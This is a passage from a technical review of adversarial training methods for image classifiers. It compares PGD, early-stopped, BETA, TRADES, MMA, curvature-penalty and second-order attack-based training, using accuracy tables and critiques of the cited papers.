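| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Increasing number of steps | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The schedule beats PGD training by 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and only 0.5 under the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares class scores instead of using cross-entropy. The gain shrinks so much under the other two attacks that it may partly come from mild gradient masking. AutoAttack would have been a better test, but it appeared a year later.

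### Stopping soon after the attack succeeds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, questioned whether training should use the most harmful change. A strong attack can push an image deep into the region of another class, so the network has to fit data in which the classes are heavily mixed. They proposed using a change that makes the network misclassify the image by only a small margin, ideally the one with the lowest loss among all such changes.

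Their method, friendly adversarial training, approximates this by stopping PGD early. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Check the network's prediction before each step.
2. If the prediction is still correct, take a normal PGD step.
3. Once the prediction is wrong, take τ more steps and stop.
4. Stop after K steps in any case.

With τ = 0, the method does not attack images that the network already misclassifies, and with τ = K, it is the same as ordinary PGD training. Early in training, most attacks succeed within a few steps. As the network becomes more robust, the average number of steps rises, so the attacks go from weak to strong without a preset threshold.

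Raising τ steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy levelled off after about two extra steps. At the usual budget, a wide network trained with the method reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network did slightly worse on both, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from the comparison that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

Combining the method with TRADES, a stronger baseline, raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 86.60% but lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 56.61% to 55.98%.

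Early stopping also allowed training with larger perturbation budgets. On a smaller network, ordinary PGD training largely failed once the budget passed about 15/255, while early-stopped training still worked. A wide network trained with early stopping at 16/255 and tested at 8/255 had 87.00% clean accuracy and 49.86% accuracy under PGD-20.

### What AutoAttack reveals

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, re-tested the early-stopped attack on a ResNet-18 under the same conditions as ordinary PGD training. They raised τ by one at two points during training:

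| Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD-10 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Early-stopped, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Clean accuracy rose by three to four points. Accuracy fell by less than one point under PGD-10, but by about two to two and a half points under AutoAttack. A test with PGD alone would therefore have missed most of the loss in robustness.

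Using fewer steps for every image seems to have much the same effect as early stopping, raising clean accuracy but lowering robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, four-step training gave clean accuracy 3.1 points higher and robust accuracy 2.9 points lower than ten-step training. These changes aren't directly comparable with those from early stopping because the networks differ.

Pang and colleagues also tried weakening the attack only at the start of training, by raising the perturbation budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack was between 48.17% and 48.48%, almost the same as the 48.51% without this warm-up. Strong early attacks therefore did no visible harm here, contrary to what Wang and colleagues found.

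Starting training with a weak attack can still save time if it doesn't reduce robustness. Replacing ten-step PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs would cut the number of passes by about 14%.

### Robust overfitting

Many of these comparisons also depend on when training stops. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The paper calls this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual, appears under the same attack used in training, and can't be detected on the training images.

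On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. The following accuracies are under PGD, with the best checkpoint chosen on the test set:

| Training | Best checkpoint | Average of last five epochs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% | 5.6 points |
| FGSM with a random start | 46.3% | 40.2% | 6.1 points |

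PGD training is more robust than TRADES at the best checkpoint but less robust at the final one. One-step training is the least robust at both, though its gap to PGD training shrinks from 10.5 to 8.4 points. An eight-point drop is sixteen times the difference between training with ten and sixteen attack steps, so a slight difference in overfitting could reverse the ranking of those two step counts if researchers compared only the final weights.

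The number of steps mattered much less under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, where one-step training reached 70.8% at its best checkpoint and PGD-10 reached 71.6%.

Robust overfitting also makes the older results for weak-to-strong and early-stopped attacks harder to interpret. Both papers compared their wide networks with the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported under PGD-20. Rice and colleagues trained a similar network with ordinary PGD training and somewhat different settings, kept the best checkpoint, and reached 57.7% under a 20-step PGD attack. That is far above the 48.70% for the FOSC schedule and the 49.86% for the best early-stopped run without TRADES. Better training settings and an earlier checkpoint thus made a much larger difference than the change of attack.

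Choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflates the reported robust accuracy, but the effect here was small. On a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen with 1,000 held-out training images had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set.

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights, hiding patches of the images and blending pairs of images. None worked better on its own than stopping early. The only improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

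Other basic settings can also affect robustness more than the choice of attack does. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. A comparison of step counts therefore can't show much if its baseline comes from another paper.

### Steps, model size or data

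Gowal and colleagues varied many settings from the same starting point, so their results allow a rough comparison of different ways to spend computation. The baseline is the 28-layer network trained with ten steps, which reached 50.80% robust accuracy and took about an hour and a half to train. The time for sixteen steps is an estimate from the number of passes:

| Change to the baseline | Gain in robust accuracy | Training time |
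|---|---|---|
| Sixteen steps instead of ten | 0.51 points | about 2.3 hours |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 | 1.01 points | about 1.5 hours |
| Weight averaging, best setting | 1.51 points | about 1.5 hours |
| 46 layers and 1.5 times the width | 1.94 points | about 5 hours |
| 500,000 extra images | 7.61 points | about 2 hours |

The extra images are by far the best use of time, at least when images that resemble the original data are available. In a separate test, going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but using a million gave slightly worse results than 500,000, probably because the added images were less relevant.

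Extra attack steps and a larger network each improve robustness by roughly 0.6 points per additional hour. A larger network also takes more computation every time someone uses it, while extra steps add computation only during training. But the gains from extra steps shrink quickly after ten, while Gowal and colleagues got further gains from still larger networks.

More data also makes longer training worthwhile. Without extra images, robust accuracy peaked at 200 epochs and was lower at 400. With 500,000 extra images, it peaked at 400 epochs and was lower at 800. Extra data therefore seems to delay robust overfitting, although it doesn't prevent it at this scale.

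Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, took this much further with 50 million images produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained vision transformers with ten-step TRADES and tested the final weights, without choosing an earlier checkpoint. The relative costs below follow from the training speeds they report:

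| Network | Epochs | Relative training cost | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base size | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| Large size | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| Base size | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| Large size | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

With about three times the original compute, longer training helped slightly more than a larger network. Accuracy was still rising at 6,000 epochs, which suggests that the generated images largely prevented robust overfitting. In a shorter experiment with the base-size network, training on the original images alone gave 56.85% accuracy under PGD-40, while training on a mixture with 90% generated images gave 73.77%.

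The 74.97% result came from an attack with the usual ten steps and is close to the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 list. Wu and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps, so using some of their computation for more steps might have made the model more robust.

On ImageNet, where larger images make each pass take more computation, researchers have used fewer steps. Rice and colleagues kept training a published ImageNet model with its original attack, which took five steps of 0.9/255 at a budget of 4/255. The steps add up to 4.5 pixel levels, enough to reach the edge of the budget from the clean image but not to cross from one edge to the other. The model's best robust accuracy was 37.3%, and with further training it fell to an average of 14.5%. A half-point gain from extra steps would be small compared with that loss.

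## What should the attack maximise during training?

Cross-entropy is still a sound choice of loss for the training attack to maximise. On a finished network, an attack that maximises a margin loss usually finds more errors than one that maximises cross-entropy. But in the most controlled comparison, networks trained against margin-loss attacks were one to three percentage points less robust than those trained against cross-entropy attacks. Attacking each wrong class separately during training seems to reduce robust overfitting, though on CIFAR-10 it takes about eight times as much computation as PGD training.

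### Why a higher loss need not mean an error

Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, although this can decide the network's answer. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues show this with two outputs that an attack might produce. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, they are:

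| Output | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | no |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | yes |

An attack that can reach both outputs and maximises cross-entropy ends at A, so it misses the error at B.

Cross-entropy and error can disagree only within a certain range of losses. If the model gives the true class a probability p above 1/2, which means a loss below 0.69, its answer must be correct. If p is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, its answer must be wrong. This corresponds to a loss above 2.30 with ten classes and above 5.30 with 200. With two classes, both thresholds are 0.69, so cross-entropy and error never disagree.

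A better solver doesn't remove the problem. Cevher and colleagues also describe a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The exact solutions for the two objectives are:

| Objective | Attacked input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | no |
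| Margin of the third class | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | yes |

Cross-entropy is highest when the attacker uses the whole budget to lower the correct score, but causing an error requires using part of it to raise one wrong score. The norm matters because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8 lets the attacker do both in full, so either objective leads to an error.

### Cross-entropy as a blurred margin

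For PGD, cross-entropy is closer to a margin loss than these examples suggest. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define a soft margin, which replaces the largest wrong-class score with a smooth combination of all of them:

$$S=\ln\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}-z_y$$

They show that the input gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the soft margin S multiplied by 1 − p. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change the gradient's signs, and PGD takes the same steps with either loss. The soft margin is never below the true margin and exceeds it by at most ln(K − 1), or 2.20 for ten classes. The excess is small when one wrong class scores far above the others, and largest when the wrong classes all score equally. In the ten-class example, output A has a soft margin of 2.09 but a true margin of −0.10, while both are 0.04 for output B.

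The maximum excess grows with the number of classes, so cross-entropy should be a worse objective on datasets with more classes. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026) fit this prediction. They attacked already trained networks of the same architecture with two versions of APGD, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a rescaled margin. Both versions take about the same time.

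| Dataset | Classes | Robust accuracy, cross-entropy attack | Robust accuracy, margin attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 2.05 points |
| SVHN | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 2.06 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 4.47 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 4.91 points |

The best fast attack started with cross-entropy and then switched to the rescaled margin, with a short stabilising phase in between. It lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 67.44% in 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.29%. Switching from margin to cross-entropy instead lowered accuracy only to 69.55%. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that no single loss was always strongest, and that combining cross-entropy with a margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05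 points on average. Neither result shows which loss is best for training.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Ideally, training would be a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises the classification error and the defender minimises it. But the error on each example jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives neither side a useful gradient. Adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy for both sides instead.

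Cevher and colleagues argue that each side needs a different replacement. The defender needs an upper bound on the error, so that lowering the bound forces the error down. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is such a bound, because p is at most 1/2 whenever the answer is wrong. The attacker needs a quantity that is positive when the answer is wrong and negative when it is right. The margin of a wrong class j, its score minus the correct score, provides this. If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed changes is positive, the change that attains it causes an error. If it is negative, no allowed change does. The training problem becomes

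$$\min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i),\qquad \delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y_i}\big[z_j(x_i+\delta)-z_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)\big]$$

The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker maximises a margin while the defender minimises cross-entropy.

The paper's claim that the usual formulation voids all guarantees of robustness is too strong. A small enough worst-case cross-entropy guarantees robustness if the inner solver is exact. The new objective also needs an exact solver, but it is a tighter bound on the worst-case error, since the loss at the point the attacker chooses can't exceed the maximum loss. In the ten-class example, dividing each loss by ln 2 gives a bound of 1.03 for the new objective and 3.18 for the old one, while the true worst-case error is 1.

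The practical version is called BETA, for Best Targeted Attack. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Start a separate change for every wrong class.
2. Move each change by a gradient step that raises its own class's margin, and project it back into the budget.
3. Repeat step 2 for T steps.
4. Keep the change with the largest margin, and update the weights to lower the cross-entropy there.

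Running the attack separately for each wrong class matters because an attack on the largest margin can climb towards a class that it cannot make the model predict. Suppose δ lies between −1 and 1 and the margins of two wrong classes are 0.8δ − 1 and −1.5δ − 1. From a positive start, an attack on the larger margin climbs to δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2 and the model's answer is still right. From a negative start, it reaches δ = −1, where the other margin is 0.5 and the answer is wrong. With two random starts, this attack succeeds 75% of the time, while one run for each class always succeeds.

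*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) used an example of this kind to motivate an earlier attack, MultiTargeted, which also targets each wrong class in turn. Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted finds the best change if the scores are linear within the budget and the solver runs once for every wrong class. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for a tuned PGD attack with the same number of gradient computations. On their MNIST network, which is much less linear, PGD lowered accuracy slightly further, to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

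BETA is also a good test of trained networks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, a 30-step version came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster on average. But targeted APGD with the same number of steps was at least as strong on all nine, so BETA's advantage seems to come from attacking each class separately, which both methods do.

### What BETA training achieved

On CIFAR-10 there are nine wrong classes, so ten-step BETA needs 90 passes through the network for the attack and one for the weights. PGD-10 training needs 11 in total. Cevher and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several methods and tested both the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and the last one. The last two columns of the table give the lowest accuracy under any of their five test attacks:

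| Training | Passes per weight update | APGD, best | APGD, last | Lowest, best | Lowest, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 | 44.36% | 42.62% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 46 | 41.44% | 41.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 91 | 44.32% | 44.12% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 181 | 45.27% | 45.25% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA training and PGD-10 training give about the same accuracy under APGD, but BETA training has higher clean accuracy (85.37% compared with 83.71%). By the last checkpoint, accuracy under APGD has fallen by 1.74 points for PGD training and by 0.20 for BETA training.

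The APGD figures understate the difference between PGD and BETA training. APGD should be the stronger attack, but 40-step PGD lowered the accuracy of the last PGD-trained checkpoint to 39.45%, over three points below APGD's result. If we take the lowest accuracy measured for each checkpoint, accuracy fell by 4.19 points with PGD training and still by only 0.20 with BETA training. BETA training therefore seems to have prevented most of the robust overfitting in this experiment.

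BETA is still not a better use of computation, because PGD training reaches about the same robustness with an eighth of the passes when the best checkpoint is kept. Five-step BETA uses four times as many passes as PGD-10, and its best checkpoint is almost three points less robust under APGD. The PGD baseline is also rather weak. The ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD-10 kept 48.51% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, which is more than 20-step BETA kept under APGD alone.

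Cevher and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong objective for the attack. Their experiment can't establish this, because BETA both changes the objective and runs nine attacks on each image instead of one. A fair control would maximise cross-entropy from nine starting points per image and train on the perturbation with the highest loss. If that also prevented robust overfitting, the extra search would be the more likely explanation.

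Other methods reduce robust overfitting without changing the attack's objective. Gowal and colleagues (2020) found that weight averaging kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs with an ordinary cross-entropy attack. Gonçalves (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, cites work by Yu and colleagues that links robust overfitting to hard labels, which give the correct class a target probability of 100%. Yu and colleagues replaced these labels with softer targets taken from the network's own predictions.

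A different attack objective may help, but cross-entropy is unlikely to be the only cause of robust overfitting. A cross-entropy attack can miss errors from the first epoch, but robust overfitting usually starts after the learning rate falls. These missed errors also don't explain why robust accuracy declines only on test images.

### The divergence in TRADES

TRADES separates the goal of classifying clean images correctly from the goal of keeping predictions stable. Its loss is

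$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and β sets the weight of the second term. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities on the attacked image are from those on the clean one. It is zero when they are the same. The clean image is therefore a minimum with no gradient, so the attack has to start slightly away from it. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a pixel level. The attack then takes ordinary PGD steps to raise the divergence.

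The attack doesn't use the correct label, so a large divergence need not be harmful. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the clean image. Lowering this to 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.31, while raising it to 0.9 gives 0.75. The attack would therefore produce the second change, which corrects the mistake. This can't happen when a two-class network already gives the correct class a probability near 1, because then only a move away from that class can produce a large divergence.

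TRADES can also cause gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds. One normal run kept 24.41% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack. Another kept 28.72% under PGD-10 but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack caused most of this drop, lowering accuracy to 12.15% by itself.

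They classed a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. With a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate, all ten CIFAR-100 runs with β = 1 were unstable, compared with seven of ten with β = 3 and none with β = 6. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs across the same three values was unstable. Cutting the learning rate during training removed the instability at β = 3 in three further CIFAR-100 runs, but not at β = 1.

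Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the KL term, because its weight gradients spiked when masking began while those of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, as happens with FGSM after catastrophic overfitting. But TRADES uses the KL divergence in both the attack and the outer update, so these measurements don't show which use is responsible.

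### The shortest change that causes an error

MMA training replaces the fixed budget with a different distance for each image. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, then updates the network to lower the cross-entropy at that point. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable update of this kind moves the decision boundary further from the image if the smallest change is unique and certain other conditions hold.

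Suppose the correct class's score leads by 3 and an attack direction reduces this lead by 0.5 per pixel level. The prediction then changes after six levels. Training at a fixed budget of eight levels would use a point beyond this boundary, while MMA training uses a point on it. For an image with a lead of 5, the boundary is ten levels away, so MMA training exceeds the eight-level budget, unlike the early-stopped attacks in the previous section, which always stay within it.

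To find the boundary for an image that the network classifies correctly, MMA training:

1. Runs PGD with the distance it stored for that image last time.
2. Searches along the line from the clean image through PGD's answer, further out if the attack failed and closer in if it succeeded.
3. Stops where the soft margin is zero, and stores the new distance.
4. Trains on that point unless the distance is above a preset maximum.

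The method does not alter images that the network already misclassifies. It looks for the shortest change only in the direction PGD happened to find, so it can overestimate the true distance.

The choice of distance matters because lowering the loss at a fixed budget can move the decision boundary towards the image. This can happen when the boundary is already closer than the budget. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is why starting with a small budget and increasing it can help when the final budget is large.

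Training only on boundary points made the loss so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues fixed this by giving the loss on clean images a weight of one third. They report that MMA training matched the best PGD-trained networks across different budgets without a carefully chosen training budget. Their CIFAR-10 tests combined 320 attacks per image, including many made for other networks. All were forms of PGD, however, so a gradient-free attack would have been a useful check on a method that tends to flatten the loss.

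### Changing only the inner objective

BETA, TRADES and MMA training all differ from PGD training in more than one way. Gowal and colleagues isolated the objective in their 2020 study by training the same wide network with ten-step attacks on cross-entropy, KL divergence or the margin loss. They tried each attack with two outer losses, cross-entropy on the attacked images and the TRADES loss. The strong test combines APGD with MultiTargeted:

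| Outer loss | Attack maximises | Clean | PGD-40 | Strong test | Strong test, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Cross-entropy | KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 54.19% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
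| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 54.47% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

With the ordinary outer loss, training with an attack that maximises the margin gives the best result under PGD-40. Under the strong test, however, it scores two points lower than maximising cross-entropy, and more than three points lower with extra images. The two-point gap is far larger than the 0.23-point variation between baseline runs. Gowal and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the two tests to gradient masking. The TRADES outer loss reduces the masking, but the margin is still the worst of the three objectives.

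This result shows that a loss that gives a stronger attack for testing can give a worse one for training. It doesn't refute BETA, because Gowal and colleagues used a single attack on the largest margin, which can get stuck, as the two-class example shows.

When the outer loss is cross-entropy, the KL attack behaves like a weaker attack, raising clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowering robust accuracy by 2.3. With the TRADES outer loss, neither attack is clearly better, since cross-entropy leads by 0.85 points without extra images and KL leads by 0.47 with them. On the smaller dataset, the outer loss matters about as much as the attack's objective. If the attack maximises cross-entropy, switching the outer loss to TRADES adds 1.96 points without extra images and 0.57 with them.

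## Do second-order, learned or mixed solvers train better models?

More sophisticated solvers have brought small or uncertain gains over PGD when attacks are bounded in a single norm. The best-tested of these methods penalises curvature in the loss. Networks trained with it remain robust under AutoAttack, but a well-trained PGD network is about as robust. The choice of solver matters much more for resisting attacks in several norms. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, training with an attack that picks the most damaging norm at each step gave 12 points more robust accuracy than running a separate attack for each norm and training on the most damaging result.

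### Using curvature without the full Hessian

First-order attacks treat the loss as a straight line at each step. A second-order approximation adds its curvature:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here g is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries. Storing one for each image in a batch of 128 takes 4.8 GB, and the computation needed to invert a Hessian grows with the cube of the input size. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) points out that even with the Hessian computed, maximizing this approximation under an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard.

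Practical methods therefore never build H. They compute its product with a chosen direction z from two gradients:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)}{h}$$

In the curved example from the first section, the slope is 4 at δ = 0 and 3.2 at δ = 0.01. The difference divided by 0.01 is −80, which is the second derivative. (SORA's cheap curvature estimate also compares two gradients.)

### Penalising curvature

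Adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, asked whether this reduction in curvature causes the robustness or merely accompanies it. Curvature can matter because it can let a smaller change to the image raise the loss by the same amount. Suppose a model's answer changes once the loss has risen by 1, and the slope at the image is 1. The attacker needs a change of length 1 if the loss rises linearly, but only 0.5 if a change of length δ raises it by δ + 2δ².

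Their method, CURE, starts from an ordinarily trained network and fine-tunes it on clean images for 20 epochs with the penalty

$$\gamma\,\lVert\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and γ sets the penalty's strength. The loss tends to curve most in roughly this direction. The penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong training attack takes about ten.

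On a wide CIFAR-10 network, CURE reached 41.4% accuracy under PGD-20, and PGD training reached 45.8%. Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 38.50% for CURE and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network. Both figures are about three points below the published ones, so unusual gradient masking doesn't seem to explain CURE's result. Flattening the loss therefore takes less computation than PGD training and produces much, but not all, of its robustness.

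SOAR also replaces the attack with a penalty. Ma and colleagues derive an upper bound on the quadratic approximation of the loss and train the network to lower that bound. The true loss can still exceed the bound because it can rise further than the approximation predicts. The approximation is especially poor when the network is confident, because the gradient and curvature at the image are then both close to zero. To reduce this error, SOAR first moves each image with a one-step attack at half the budget and computes the penalty there.

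SOAR's accuracy under PGD is a misleading measure of its robustness. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a SOAR-trained ResNet-18 with 56.06% accuracy under PGD but 19.66% under AutoAttack. Ma and colleagues also reported that SOAR is vulnerable to AutoAttack.

### Making a weak solver sufficient

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, kept an inner solver but gave it a different task. Instead of looking for the highest loss, it looks for the point where the loss differs most from a straight line:

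$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

If δ* is the point the solver finds, the outer update lowers

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta^{*\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

The last term penalises a steep slope. Qin and colleagues argue that the penalty on γ can be enough by itself because, with cross-entropy and under some approximations, a small γ also keeps the slope term small. In their tests on CIFAR-10, adding the slope penalty still raised accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% under a strong attack.

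In the curved example, the gap from the straight line is largest at δ = 0.1, where it reaches 0.4. The penalty on γ therefore detects the curve at the point where FGSM training misses it. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) applies a related idea to one-step training by penalising the gap at the FGSM point.

Qin and colleagues compared their method with several others on the same wide 40-layer network. Both test attacks maximise a margin, but MultiTargeted tries every wrong class separately:

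| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| Local linearisation | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

PGD training scores highest under the weaker attack but falls three points behind local linearisation under the stronger one. Croce and Hein later measured 52.84% robust accuracy for the locally linearised network under AutoAttack, so its published figure was sound. In the same re-test, Rice and colleagues' PGD-trained network scored 53.42%. Because the networks and training settings differ, this doesn't refute the gain that Qin and colleagues found, but it shows that PGD training can reach the same level.

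The CIFAR-10 result is also little evidence about weak solvers, because local linearisation used 15 steps there. In a separate experiment with two steps, it reached 44.50% accuracy against the MultiTargeted attack, while two-step PGD training got 0%. That baseline seems to have failed because of its settings, since Gowal and colleagues' two-step PGD training reached 47.75% on a similar network under a comparable test. With one step, local linearisation reached only 1.60%.

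The best evidence that a weak solver can be enough comes from ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, two-step local linearisation kept 47.00% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.70% for 30-step PGD training. It took 7 hours to train, while PGD took 36 on the same hardware. The test used 1,000 images, enough for a seven-point difference to be meaningful, but it didn't include AutoAttack or MultiTargeted.

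Most of that gain seems to come from the penalty on steepness. Without it, accuracy on ImageNet was 41.30%, only 1.6 points above PGD training. The advantage disappeared at 16/255. There, local linearisation with ten steps reached 6.10%, compared with 6.30% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was much lower.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found a similar overlap between the two properties. On ImageNet, penalising the size of the gradient made the loss about a hundred times closer to linear than ordinary training did, and three-step PGD training made it even closer.

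### Training on second-order attacks

Qian and colleagues use curvature to build the attack itself. For a quadratic loss, the slope is zero at δ = −H⁻¹g, which in the curved example gives 4/80 = 0.05, the location of the peak. To avoid inverting H, they approximate H⁻¹g with a weighted sum of g, Hg, H²g and so on. Each extra term needs one more gradient, and the solver adds terms until the remaining error is small.

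The published formula leaves out the minus sign. The step H⁻¹g still goes uphill where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but in the curved example it leads to δ = −0.05 and lowers the loss by 0.3. The attack is therefore less closely tied to the peak of the quadratic approximation than the derivation suggests.

Training on these attacks gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than PGD-7 training in most of their tests:

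| Dataset and network | PGD-7 training | Second-order training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 40.59% | 45.98% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 42.62% | 47.53% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 48.66% | 52.99% |
| MNIST, wide network | 44.51% | 45.22% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 49.10% | 39.10% |

The gain that Qian and colleagues' second-order method shows on CIFAR-10 holds under AutoAttack, but their baseline is weak. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD-10 and got 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the second-order result. Qian and colleagues trained every network for 300 epochs, so robust overfitting may have lowered their baseline.

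The MNIST results are harder to accept. Both training methods gave less than 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network keeps 88.50% accuracy at a budget nearly ten times as large. The paper also lists the same clean and PGD accuracies for SOAR on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, which suggests a copying error.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. At the recommended precision, it needs at least 65 terms per iteration on CIFAR-10, so three iterations take about 200 gradient computations, compared with seven for PGD-7. According to another part of the paper, 15 terms are enough, which would still mean nearly 50 gradient computations. A fair test would give PGD training the same computation and stop both methods at their best checkpoints.

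### Frank-Wolfe steps

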